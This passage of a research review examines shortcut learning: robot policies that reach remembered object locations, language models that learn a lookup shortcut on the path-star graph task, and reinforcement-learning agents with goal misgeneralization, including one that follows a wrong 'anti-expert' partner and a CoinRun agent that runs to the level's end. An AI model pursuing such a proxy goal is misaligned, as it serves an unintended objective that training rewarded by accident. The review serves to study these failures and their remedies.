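| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 63.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 65.6% |

In one group of tasks, the researchers also removed the old target from the scene. Contact with the requested object then rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, averaged over the three models. The models were often able to reach the requested object, but went to the familiar one instead when it was present.

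Rewording the instruction is a weaker test, because a model can do well either by understanding the new wording or by ignoring it. *LIBERO-Plus* found OpenVLA-OFT almost unaffected by changed wording, and the results of Fang and colleagues make it more likely that the model hardly uses the words. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) added irrelevant words to LIBERO instructions. SmolVLA lost 36.3 percentage points on average, while six other models changed by at most 4.5. SmolVLA was also the model that resisted the camera cue, so words, including irrelevant ones, may have more influence on its actions.

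Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, studied π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 by copying internal activity from one run into another. Both models reacted strongly to empty instructions and direction words, but comparatively little to instructions naming an object that was not there.

### Instructions that recall a place

A robot can respond to an instruction without looking for the object it names. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran six models on five LIBERO tasks and recorded where the gripper first closed. When they swapped the positions of the requested object and another object, five models went almost exclusively to where the requested object had been in training, and π0.5 found the moved object in only 42 of 200 runs.

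Next, the researchers kept the scene the same but asked for a different object. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA still went to the location for the scene's original task, so SmolVLA's resistance to the camera cue did not carry over to these scenes. π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 went to where the newly requested object had been in training. The instruction does affect these three models, but it does so by selecting a location from training. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which altered instructions triggered other behaviours from the demonstrations.

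This is another tie. While the object stays where it was in training, finding it and remembering its place lead to the same movement.

Zhang and colleagues then asked whether π0.5 fails to locate the moved object or locates it and goes elsewhere. The instruction can influence the model's actions through two paths. The image positions can attend to the object's name and pass on its location, or the action positions can attend to the instruction directly. The researchers blocked each path in turn and counted only the reaches that memory could not explain.

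| Paths open | Moved object reached, of 200 |
|---|---|
| Both | 29 |
| Direct path only | 0 |
| Path through the image only | 64 |

So π0.5 does compute where the object is, but the direct path pulls the arm back to the object's old position. In the original scenes, the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 runs with the direct path blocked. Neither cut helped π0. Its attention did not follow moved objects, even before it trained on LIBERO.

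This complicates remedies that strengthen the influence of the instruction as a whole. *LangForce* rewards a model for actions from which the instruction can be guessed. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested it in *APT* on LIBERO's Spatial tasks. With new instructions, it succeeded in 48% of runs, compared with 1% for π0.5. But when the instruction stayed the same and the objects moved, it succeeded in only 11%, compared with 20% for π0.5. Training a model to tie its actions more closely to the instruction may also make it rely more on remembered locations.

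Xu and colleagues propose training the action module to produce movements before giving it any instructions. They argue that an untrained module learns visual shortcuts and sends back noisy gradients that damage the vision-language model. In their tests on the Spatial, Object and Goal tasks, their method achieved 33% success with new instructions, while π0.5 stayed below 1%. Zhang and colleagues ran the same kind of test and got 30.9% for Xu's model and 29.6% for π0.5. Almost all of the disagreement is in the score for π0.5, and until someone explains it, the benefit of the method is uncertain.

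Without changing the model's weights, Fang and colleagues compute its action with and without the instruction and exaggerate the difference. This raised π0.5's rate of contact with the requested object from 30.8% to 40.5% in their tests. Zhang and colleagues found that the method can make performance worse when objects are moved. Successful reaches for a can of soup fell from 21 to 5 out of 50, and most of the failed attempts ended where the soup used to be.

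Their own method treats the two paths separately. Like a diffusion policy, π0.5 refines noise into an action chunk, in its case by following a predicted velocity v. At each step, Zhang and colleagues measure how v changes when they block the path through the image (v_g) and when they block the direct path (v_d), and then use

ṽ = v + 5v_g − v_d

On LIBERO's Object tasks with moved objects, the share of runs that reached the target rose from 22.0% to 52.6%, and the success rate from 16.6% to 40.8%. On the original tasks, the success rate fell from 96.7% to 95.2%. The factor of 5 was chosen using trials that were also part of the evaluation, which may inflate the result somewhat.

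The gains varied by object. Successful reaches for the milk rose from 0 to 46 out of 50, but reaches for the barbecue sauce did not improve. The model's attention showed little preference for the sauce when the instruction named it, so there was no signal of its location to amplify.

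## Language models that copy revealed steps and do not learn to plan

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In next-token training, the model receives a text by someone else and predicts each token from the ones before it. This is behavioural cloning, in which the writer is the expert, the text so far is the observation and the next token is the action. If a question p has the answer r₁, r₂ and so on, the loss for that answer is

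L(θ) = −Σᵢ log π(rᵢ | p, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁; θ)

Language models are usually trained with teacher forcing, meaning that the earlier tokens in the input are always the expert's, even where the model would have written something else. In use, the model continues from its own tokens, so it can drift like any cloned policy. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) point out that people who worry about drift usually assume training has at least produced a model that predicts the expert's next token well. They designed a task in which training fails to produce such a model.

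### A graph with one decision

In the path-star task, arms of numbered nodes spread out from a central node. The model receives the edges in random order, followed by the centre and the last node of one arm, and has to write out that arm from the centre. With two arms of five nodes, counting the centre in both, an example could look like this:

- Edges: 7→33, 12→28, 61→19, 40→7, 19→84, 12→40, 33→5, 28→61
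- Question: from 12 to 84
- Answer: 12, 28, 61, 19, 84

The first number of the answer, 12, is already in the question. By the time the model has to predict 61, teacher forcing has revealed 28. Only one edge starts at 28, so the model can look up that edge and copy its other end. It can find 19 and 84 the same way. Only the step from 12 to 28 needs planning, because two edges start at 12. To choose between them, the model has to trace the arm back from 84 through 19 and 61 to 28.

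A model that guesses this step and looks up the rest has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, on the token 28 and almost none on the other tokens. When given the expert's earlier tokens, it predicts 90% of the answer's tokens correctly, or 97.5% if the arms have 20 nodes. With either arm length, it writes the correct path only half the time.

Bachmann and Nagarajan call the lookup the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary movements. The model uses the previous node in the answer as its cue and does not learn which arm leads to the goal. Most of the robots' cues helped to predict the same action that later went wrong, whereas this cue helps only with the steps after the decision at the centre.

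Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer (the standard design for language models), the larger pretrained GPT-2 Large, and the recurrent network Mamba on 200,000 graphs of one shape, with node numbers drawn from a set of 100. On new graphs of the same shape, all three succeeded about as often as guessing would, which is 50% of the time with two arms, 20% with five and 10% with ten.

In a crossed test, the experimenters replaced the first step with a random neighbour of the centre. On graphs with up to ten arms, the models followed that neighbour's arm to its end 96% to 100% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

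*Looking beyond the next token* (2025) adds that a wrong first step can lead to more errors, but this drift does not cause the failure here. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied the correct first step, the small transformer completed even 40-node paths almost without error.

### How the lookup removes the lesson

A transformer can learn the lookup easily, because attention lets it find an earlier copy of a token and read off the token next to it. The loss on the later tokens then falls to almost zero, so they produce almost no gradient. Those tokens could otherwise have taught the model to trace arms backwards, since 19 is one step back from 84, and 61 is two steps back.

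The model then has to learn the first step from that step's loss alone. In the example, this takes a chain of three backward lookups. One wrong link makes the answer no better than a guess, so getting only some links right doesn't lower the loss. If the network had ten candidate operations for each link, it would have to find the one correct combination out of 1,000. For arms of 20 nodes, it would be one out of 10¹⁸. These figures apply to blind search. Bachmann and Nagarajan note that a network biased towards repeating one operation would have far fewer combinations to try.

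*The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) compares learning the first step to learning parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of ones. It proves that any parity problem can be written as a path-star graph. The centre has two neighbours, 1 and −1, and each bit determines the next node on each arm. If the first bit is 0, node 1 leads to 2, and −1 leads to −2. If it is 1, the arms cross, so 1 leads to −2, and −1 leads to 2. The bits 1, 0, 1 produce the arms 1, −2, −3, 4 and −1, 2, 3, −4. The arm that ends at 4 begins at 1 because the arms crossed an even number of times. A model that always finds the right first step can therefore compute parity.

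Gradient descent struggles with long parities because a rule that ignores even one bit does no better than guessing. But a parity of three bits is easy to learn, so the comparison with parity cannot fully explain why networks fail on arms of five nodes. Part of the difficulty must come from having to find the arms in a shuffled list of random numbers.

The lookup might also trap the network in a local minimum where it cannot learn the first step. To test this, Bachmann and Nagarajan trained GPT-2 Large to output only the first step, which left nothing to look up, but the model still did no better than guessing. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, ran the same test with a smaller transformer, and none of 44 training runs succeeded. The first step is therefore hard to learn on its own, and the lookup makes it harder by fitting tokens that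 could otherwise have helped the network learn it.

Two other versions of the training support this account. In one, Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced every revealed token of the answer with the same dummy token, so the model had to predict the whole path from the question. In the other, they reversed the answer, so the model started at the goal, which has only one incoming edge, and could look up each step. The table gives GPT-2 Large's accuracy on new graphs.

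| Graph | Ordinary training | First step only | Answer hidden | Path reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms of 5 nodes | 48.9% | 50.2% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 arms of 20 nodes | 49.2% | 50.4% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| 5 arms of 5 nodes | 19.4% | 18.9% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 arms of 5 nodes | 10.3% | 10.4% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 arms of 5 nodes | 3.5% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 99.9% |

With the answer hidden, the model learned the steps of the path in order from last to first, as expected if the later tokens teach it to trace the arm backwards. But hiding the answer also makes training harder. In most failed cases, the model could not fit even the training graphs. The two networks trained from scratch solved only one graph shape between them.

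### Fixed and fresh training data

Bachmann and Nagarajan's models saw the same 200,000 graphs repeatedly and eventually fit them perfectly, except on some graphs with 20 arms. They memorised the first step for each graph and looked up the rest, which brings the training loss to zero. On a fixed set of graphs, the intended policy can only match that loss. Memorised steps do not help on a new graph, and a formula in Frydenlund (2025), *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, gives about 10¹⁸ possible questions with two arms of five nodes, even before shuffling the edges.

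In the tie between camera view and instruction, no one could tell from the recordings which of the two mattered. But here, the model could learn the task from the same 200,000 graphs once the experimenters hid or reversed the answer.

If every training graph is new, the model cannot memorise them, and the intended policy's loss on the first step is ln 2 lower than that of guessing. Frydenlund trained small transformers on 100 million fresh graphs, and they still guessed, even on graphs with only nine nodes. Training failed to find the lower-loss policy, either because it moves away from guessing too slowly or because guessing is a true local minimum.

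### Graphs that contain easier exercises

If the lookup causes the failure, next-token training should work better on a graph that does not allow it. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* using binary trees, in which every node on the way to the goal has two branches. The previous node no longer determines the next one, so the model has to plan every step. Next-token training stayed at 50% accuracy on path-star graphs with two arms at every training set size they tried, but on trees its accuracy rose with more data and with larger models.

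The tree may also help because it contains short planning problems that could prepare the model for longer ones, while a path-star graph contains only the longest. At the last branch before the goal, the model can find the right step by tracing back one edge, and at the branch before that, it has to trace back two.

Frydenlund argues in the 2025 paper that such easier exercises matter more than removing the lookup. Several changes to training made small path-star graphs learnable:

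- The question names a random node on the arm instead of always naming the last one, so some of the paths are short.
- The training set mixes arms of different lengths.
- The model trains on trees in which the correct path has side branches, and the test uses ordinary path-star graphs.
- Random parts of the revealed answer are missing or wrong.

In the first two cases, the lookup works as well as before, so preventing it can't be necessary. Hu and colleagues had tried naming nodes partway along the arm and found no benefit. When Frydenlund repeated this with a fixed set of graphs and 100 node numbers, as in the original task, only 3 of 20 runs succeeded, so an experimenter who did just a few runs could easily have missed the effect.

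Another of Frydenlund's experiments casts doubt on whether planning is the difficulty. Before answering, the models had to list the first and last node of every arm, which requires no choice between arms. They found the first nodes and put them in order, but could not match them with the right last nodes. Only 4 of 80 runs learned the task. The models could not learn to follow an arm from one end to the other without writing down the nodes in between.

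The task is also harder for transformers of this kind because each position can use information only from earlier positions. The model can collect information about the arm in one direction if 61→19 comes before 19→84 in the list, and in the other direction if it comes after, so it has to learn a rule for each direction. When Frydenlund kept the edges of each arm in order but mixed the arms together, models could learn small graphs without any other help.

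The 2024 paper reported even better results, with success in every run, from keeping each arm's edges together and putting the question first. But in that arrangement, the first step is always the same number of places before the goal in the list. The model can therefore find it by counting back, so its success is weak evidence that it can trace an arm.

None of these changes to training kept working as the arms became longer or more numerous. Frydenlund also found little support for his earlier idea that the task is hard because the answer depends on a single token of the question, the goal. If that were the reason, naming several nodes of the arm should have helped more than naming one random node, but it helped less. He considers the test inconclusive because the extra nodes may have added noise.

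### A graph stored in the weights

In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) stored the graph in the network's weights instead of giving it in the input. All their examples come from one large graph with thousands of arms. The model memorises the edges in both directions and learns the full paths to 75% of the arm ends. In the test, it receives the end of one of the remaining arms and has to write the path to it.

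Next-token training succeeded on graphs with up to 50,000 nodes, reaching 100% accuracy in the best cases. On a graph with 10,000 arms, a random guess at the first step would be right 0.01% of the time.

The lookup is available in this version too, because each node after the first step has only one successor. It does no harm here because the models can learn the first step without help from the later tokens. They succeeded even when trained on the first step alone. Learning the lookup slowly could also have left enough time for training on the later tokens to teach the models the first step, but they did not learn the path from its end backwards, as they had when Bachmann and Nagarajan hid the answer.

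The model can find the first step because of how it represents the nodes. It stores a vector, or list of numbers, for each node, and after training, nodes on the same arm had similar vectors. The model can therefore pick the neighbour of the centre whose vector is closest to the goal's, which takes one comparison instead of a chain of lookups. When the researchers froze the vectors at their random starting values, the models failed to learn the first step.

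This shortcut through the vectors cannot help in the original task because the numbers are reassigned in every example, so 28 may be next to 61 in one graph and far from it in another. Noroozizadeh and colleagues do not fully know why gradient descent arranges the vectors this way. It did so even when training covered only single edges. On tiny graphs, the network could fit the edges after two training steps by storing them as a table, but it still developed the arrangement over about 100 steps.

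### Predicting more than the next token

Multi-token prediction keeps the expert's earlier tokens in the input but trains the model to predict several future tokens at once, each through a separate output. Action chunking is the equivalent in robotics. In Huang and colleagues' version, the extra outputs are used only during training, and the trained model still generates one token at a time. With 500,000 training graphs, each with two arms of five nodes, predicting one extra token raised accuracy from 50% to 100%.

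In the example graph, the extra output creates the easier exercises that ordinary training lacks. After the 28, the model has to predict the 19, which it can find by going back one edge from the goal. Predicting the 61 after the 12 takes two edges, and predicting the first step takes three. Huang and colleagues mathematically analysed a smaller case, with two arms of three nodes and a simplified transformer with two attention layers. They did not test whether models learn five-node graphs in this order, from the easiest step to the hardest.

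In that case, the input ends with the goal followed by the centre. A solution has two parts:

1. The first layer reads the token just before the centre, which is the goal.
2. The second layer finds the edge that ends at the goal and outputs the node where it starts.

Under next-token training, the untrained second layer gives every position equal weight. The correct output, the middle node, appears somewhere in the edge list but never in the position just before the centre. The gradient therefore shifts the first layer's attention away from the goal and towards the edge list. Multi-token prediction adds an output that reads the first layer directly and is trained to predict the goal, so its gradient shifts the first layer's attention towards the goal. Once the first layer attends to the goal, the second can learn to find the edge.

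The proof starts from attention weights of zero and trains the two layers in turn, so it does not show that ordinary training gets stuck permanently. It does offer an explanation for the failure other than a weak gradient, which is that the first training steps can go in the wrong direction. Huang and colleagues found similar attention patterns in an ordinary eight-layer transformer trained with multi-token prediction on five arms of five nodes.

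Multi-token prediction also beat next-token training in most tests on binary trees, where there is no lookup to avoid. On 3-SAT, which requires choosing true or false for each variable so that a set of conditions holds, accuracy was 10.4% with next-token training and 87.5% when the model predicted seven tokens at a time. In Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

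### Training the model to summarise what comes next

Hu and colleagues give a small example of what next-token training can leave out. Suppose the only texts are ACA and BCB. The second letter is always C, so the model's internal state after the first letter can be the same for A and B. To predict the third letter, the model can look back at the first. Such a model predicts every token as well as possible, but its state after the first letter lacks the information needed to predict the third. A state that contains everything needed to predict the rest of the text is called a belief state.

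Hu and colleagues' Belief State Transformer has two encoders. One reads the text from the beginning up to some point, and the other reads from the end back to a later point. From the two states, the model predicts the token that follows the first part and the token that precedes the second. For the sequences ACA and BCB, it sometimes has to predict the last letter from its state after reading only the first, so that state must differ between A and B.

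In the path-star example, the model might receive everything up to the 12, plus the 19 and 84 from the other end, and have to predict the 61. The second encoder never sees the edge list, so the state after the 12 has to contain the arm. Once it does, the first step is easy. In use, the model writes from left to right as usual, without the second encoder's text.

Trained on 8 million graphs with 50 possible node numbers, this model solved graphs with two arms of 5 nodes, five arms of 5 and two arms of 20. A model trained on next-token prediction did no better than chance on all three, and training with the answer hidden worked only on the smallest. Without the backward prediction or the second encoder, this model also did no better than chance.

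Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, get a similar effect without a second encoder. They add a small network that predicts the model's next internal state from its current state and the next token. Training penalises the difference between the predicted and actual states. The state after an A must therefore contain enough information, together with the C, to predict the state after AC, which in turn has to produce another A. As a result, earlier states come to carry information about later tokens.

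Teoh and colleagues also tested their method under the harder conditions of the original task, with 200,000 fixed graphs and 100 node numbers. It solved nearly all new graphs with two arms of 10 nodes, five arms of 5 and seven arms of 7. The Belief State Transformer solved the first two shapes but began to fail on the third. In these tests, the small network predicted far enough ahead to reach the goal from the centre, so the results do not show how well the method works when the goal is further away than the network predicts.

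On Countdown, Teoh and colleagues' models scored 33.1% with next-token training and 42.3% with the Belief State Transformer. With a prediction horizon of eight tokens, multi-token prediction scored 57.3% and next-latent prediction scored 58.7%. With a horizon of one step, next-latent prediction still scored 54.8%, while multi-token prediction fell to 39.2%.

The experimenters also trained models on random taxi routes through Manhattan. On recorded routes, every model's top prediction was always a legal turn. When the experimenters replaced three quarters of the turns with random legal ones on unfamiliar trips, the next-token model completed 85% of routes validly, while the models with multi-token or next-latent prediction completed 95%. As with driving policies, this difference had not shown up in the scores on recordings.

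### Changing the order of the text

Reversing the path was the most reliable remedy in Bachmann and Nagarajan's tests, but it requires knowing which order makes each step easy. People know that order for addition. The first digit of a sum depends on carries from all the later digits, so writing the last digit first breaks the problem into small steps. A small transformer learned three-digit addition from the fewest examples when the digits were reversed. It needed somewhat more examples with the answer hidden, and still more with ordinary training.

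*The Factorization Curse* (2024) studies training that does not depend on any one order, so that the model learns to predict text both forwards and backwards. This avoids having to choose the right order for each task. Bachmann and Nagarajan cite evidence that models predict reversed text less well, so reversing everything is not a solution for ordinary language.

A model can also change the order by writing intermediate steps before its answer. If it first writes 84, 19, 61, 28, each step is a lookup, and 28 is already in the context when the answer begins. Teacher forcing works well on such texts if the training data contain the intermediate steps. In the original task, those steps appear only in the answer, after the decision they would have helped the model make.

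### Stories and large models

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect, but have not tested, that the same failure affects story-writing. In their example, a friend betrays the hero, and a later chapter reveals that the friend was a double agent. The author planned the revelation before writing the betrayal. But a model in training is given the betrayal and the backstory before it has to predict the revelation, so it can infer the revelation from them. It may never learn to write a betrayal that prepares for a later revelation, and may instead invent twists and explain them afterwards.

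Frydenlund considers the wider claim unfounded or at best very limited, since small changes make the path-star task learnable with ordinary teacher forcing. Real text varies in length and contains many short planning problems alongside long ones, and this kind of variety helped in his experiments. He also advises against using the task to compare planning methods, because its difficulty may come from features that other problems lack, such as meaningless node numbers.

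The path-star experiments show that a model trained to predict an expert's text can predict most of it very well from the expert's earlier choices, yet learn little about how to make those choices. They are not evidence that large language models cannot plan. The networks in all these experiments were small by the standards of 2026 and had to answer immediately, whereas large models now routinely write out their reasoning first. Huang and colleagues also note that leading models such as DeepSeek-V3 have used multi-token prediction in training.

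A richer training signal has so far had only a small effect on general language models. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. Average accuracy on eight standard benchmarks was 58.8% with next-token training, 58.7% with multi-token prediction and 59.2% with next-latent prediction. Most of these benchmarks are multiple choice, so they hardly test whether a model can plan a long text.

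## An agent that follows its partner and does not search for itself

Unlike a cloned policy, an agent trained by reinforcement learning can try other actions and see what happens, but it can still end up copying. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that follows a partner into one penalty after another, although training rewarded it only for its own results, not for following.

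### The wrong partner

The agent moves through a simulated landscape that contains several coloured spheres. It earns points by visiting them in a particular cycle, in either direction. The cycle changes with every episode, so the agent has to work it out each time. The first sphere always gives +1. After that, each correct sphere gives +1 and each wrong one −1, and after a wrong one the agent carries on as if it had just started. The agent receives the previous step's reward as an input, so it can observe every penalty.

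In training, a scripted bot was often present and visited the spheres in the correct order. For the test, Shah and colleagues replaced it with an "anti-expert", which always goes to a wrong sphere next. In 100 runs in worlds with obstacles and five spheres, the agent followed the anti-expert and on average scored far below a random policy. Standing still or moving at random usually earns 0 or 1 point. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place, which loses no points. The agent loses so many points with the anti-expert because it is still good at getting from sphere to sphere.

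Under the intended policy, the agent follows the bot until a penalty shows that the bot is wrong, and then searches on its own. To do this, the agent must treat a penalty as evidence against its partner, remember which moves it has already tried, and choose among the remaining ones. But the bot was never wrong in training, so always following it would have led to the same actions and the same reward as the intended policy.

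The agent comes from a Google DeepMind project whose first report, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), describes a more revealing test. The bot showed the correct cycle for 900 steps, half the episode, and then switched to a wrong one. The agent kept following the bot, even though it did not need to search and only had to continue the cycle that had just earned it points. It could continue a cycle without the bot, since in other tests it kept repeating one for several further stretches of 900 steps after the bot had disappeared.

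### Four phases of training

The final version of the DeepMind study shows how the following developed. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, measured how much an agent gains from the bot with

CT = ½(A_full − A_solo)/E + ½(A_half − A_solo)/E

Here E is the bot's score, and the three A terms are the agent's scores when the bot stays for the whole episode (full), leaves halfway (half) or never appears (solo). In a small, empty world with four spheres, training passed through four phases. The table uses idealised scores to show where the values of CT come from.

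| Phase | Behaviour | A_full | A_half | A_solo | CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learns to move around | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Follows the bot | E | E/2 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 3 | Follows, then repeats the cycle from memory | E | E | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | Finds the cycle alone | E | E | E | 0 |

In the actual run, CT rose to 0.75, approached 1, and then fell back towards 0 while the score kept rising. By phase 4 the agent tried spheres, worked out the cycle from the rewards and repeated it.

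The four spheres in this world allow only three different cycles, ignoring direction. Any two spheres are opposite each other in only one of the three, so a single wrong move is enough to identify the correct cycle, and a good searcher incurs at most one penalty per episode. With five spheres there are twelve cycles, and a good searcher may need several wrong moves.

The phase 4 agent also outperformed the bot, which already visits the spheres in an optimal order. The bot's script takes it through the centre of each sphere, but touching the edge is enough to score, so the agent could take shorter routes.

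### Which parts of training mattered

Bhoopchand and colleagues then removed parts of the training to see which ones the agent needed. Besides the bot, the training had four other parts. The network had a memory that carried information from step to step. An extra loss trained the network to predict the bot's position relative to the agent. The bot vanished and reappeared during episodes. The worlds gradually became larger, bumpier and more crowded with obstacles. The researchers trained each version ten times. They tested the first four changes in simple worlds with five spheres and the last two in complex worlds.

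| Change to training | Result |
|---|---|
| No bot | No points; the agent avoids the spheres |
| No memory | No points |
| No prediction of the bot's position | No points; the agent ignores the bot |
| Bot always visible | Learns faster at first, but cannot continue alone |
| Random mix of easy and hard worlds | About half the usual CT |
| Hardest worlds from the start | Hardly learns |

Agents without a bot show the usual kind of exploration failure. Their random movements rarely took them through several spheres in the right order, so they had little reward to learn from and settled on the safe choice of touching nothing. None of them discovered the search that appeared in phase 4. Bhoopchand and colleagues conclude that an agent has to learn to follow before it can learn to experiment. Following probably helps because it takes the agent through long rewarded sequences, from which it can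 learn that the order matters.

The agent that did not predict the bot's position failed for a different reason. The bot was demonstrating the correct cycle in front of it, and following would have paid, but nothing trained the network to represent where the bot was. Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain how this can happen. Suppose a novice has to pick up a key and open a door to reach a reward, and an expert opens the door while the novice is watching. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the gradient for an episode is

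∇J = Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) · Rₜ

where sₜ is what the novice observes at step t, aₜ is its action and Rₜ is the reward it goes on to collect. If the novice never reaches the reward, every Rₜ is zero, and so is the gradient, whatever the expert showed.

As a remedy, Ndousse and colleagues also trained the network to predict its next observation. An opening door is hard to predict, so the prediction error produces a gradient even in an episode without reward. The network then learns features that describe doors and experts, which the policy can use later. DeepMind's position loss teaches useful features more directly, because its designers specified that the network should track the bot.

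### What hiding the bot teaches

Early in the training of DeepMind's best agent, the bot appeared or vanished about 20 times per 1,800-step episode. If the bot is visible half the time, an agent that only follows it earns about half the bot's score. An agent that remembers the cycle after one round can keep scoring while the bot is away, so training reinforces remembering it.

When the bot is hidden, the agent can fill the gaps with what the bot showed earlier, so it does not have to look for the cycle itself. This differs from the baker's example, where hiding the clock forced the policy to look at the crust. An agent trained this way no longer needs the bot to be present, but it still relies on the bot being right. When Bhoopchand and colleagues had the bot demonstrate a wrong cycle and then disappear, the agent went on repeating the wrong cycle alone. They also found that, over 1,000 trials,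 every cycle the agent completed correctly went in the direction the bot had shown, even though both directions earn the same reward.

### Trials, gradients and episodes that pay

The training of the agent that followed the anti-expert lacked episodes in which acting independently increased its reward. The agent does not seem to have lacked trials or gradient. The same learning method had produced searching in the small world, and the position loss had already given the network the features it needed to keep track of the bot.

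This was partly deliberate. The designers widened the range of worlds when CT rose above 0.85 and narrowed it when CT fell below 0.75, which kept the agent in worlds where it gained a lot from the bot. In a simpler experiment, enlarging the world as the agent improved was enough on its own to keep CT above 0.7 and prevent phase 4. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* explains that the team was studying imitation, so it wanted following the bot to remain better than acting independently, and it left phase 4 for later work.

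The evidence from phase 4 is limited, though, because it comes from a small, empty world with four spheres. In a large world with obstacles and five spheres, a search takes longer and the agent has to remember its results for longer, so reinforcement learning might not have taught the agent to search there even if searching had increased its reward.

It is also uncertain whether a phase 4 agent would ignore an anti-expert, because training never taught it what to do when a visible partner is wrong. CT compares scores, so it would be close to 0 even for an agent that follows whenever it sees a bot and searches only when it is alone. Scores above the bot's suggest that the agent was not simply following it, but pairing a phase 4 agent with an anti-expert would be a better test.

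Bhoopchand and colleagues and Shah and colleagues both suggest training with more varied partners, including unreliable ones. Shah and colleagues tested the general idea in CoinRun, a video game where the agent must reach a coin. When the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, the agent learned to run to the end, and it usually ignored a coin placed halfway. The reward was correct throughout training, but running to the end always earned it. Placing the coin at random within the last fifth of the level during training was enough to make the agent go for coins anywhere. A little variety in training can therefore teach an agent the intended goal instead of another that earns the same reward, provided that the designers know what to vary.

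### Learning when to stop following

In some experiments, agents did learn to manage without their expert. DeepMind's *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that its learners became able to solve a nine-room maze alone when the expert appeared less and less often during training. Ndousse and colleagues trained agents alternately with experts and alone, in a flat grid version of the sphere task. These agents followed experts only when it helped, and when tested alone they did better than agents that had always trained alone.

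Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, come closer to training with unreliable partners. Their agents get several attempts at the same task, such as finding the right order of goals on a grid, alongside a demonstrator that knows the answer. Two changes discourage blind following:

1. The demonstrator becomes visible less often with each attempt. With five attempts, the agent sees it in 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and finally 0% of steps.
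2. The experimenters corrupt the demonstrator's information about the task. It then still heads purposefully for a goal, but sometimes for the wrong one.

After training, the best agent of one generation becomes the demonstrator for the next. Later generations outperformed both earlier ones and agents that had the same total experience in a single lifetime. This is indirect evidence that the agents follow selectively, because a generation that copied every mistake of the last could hardly improve on it. Such a generation could still have improved by exploring where the demonstrator showed nothing, so a demonstrator that is always wrong would be a stricter test. The progress also depends on the experimenters picking the best agent of each generation.

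Another approach makes the decision to follow part of the learning method. In *Peer Learning* (2023), agents learn together and recommend actions to one another, and each agent decides whom to trust from the rewards it received after taking a peer's advice. An agent using such a rule would stop trusting the anti-expert after a few penalties. *Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning* (2026) studies a simpler setting, in which each learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards and can draw on what others do. It does not assume that any of them is an expert, and it notes that an expert for one learner may not be an expert for another.

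### Could reward rescue a cloned policy?

A policy could also copy the recordings through cloning and then practise for reward through reinforcement learning. The partner experiments suggest that this removes a shortcut only if the practice includes situations where the shortcut lowers the policy's reward.

A car that repeats its last action would encounter such situations on its own, since it loses time whenever it waits through a green light. It would need little exploration, because one random press of the accelerator changes the last action, which the policy then keeps repeating. It would still have to learn from reward to look at the light, since a car that sets off at random will also run red lights. De Haan and colleagues' search by game score supports the idea that reward can expose this kind of shortcut.

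If a robot has learned to choose its task by the camera view, practice would not help as long as every instruction still came with its usual camera, because following the view would earn full reward, just as following the bot did. The practice would have to include instructions paired with cameras other than their usual ones.

Reward would probably add little on the path-star graphs. A language model that guesses between two arms already tries both. Rewarding the correct arm would only identify the right first step, and training on the first step alone had already failed.
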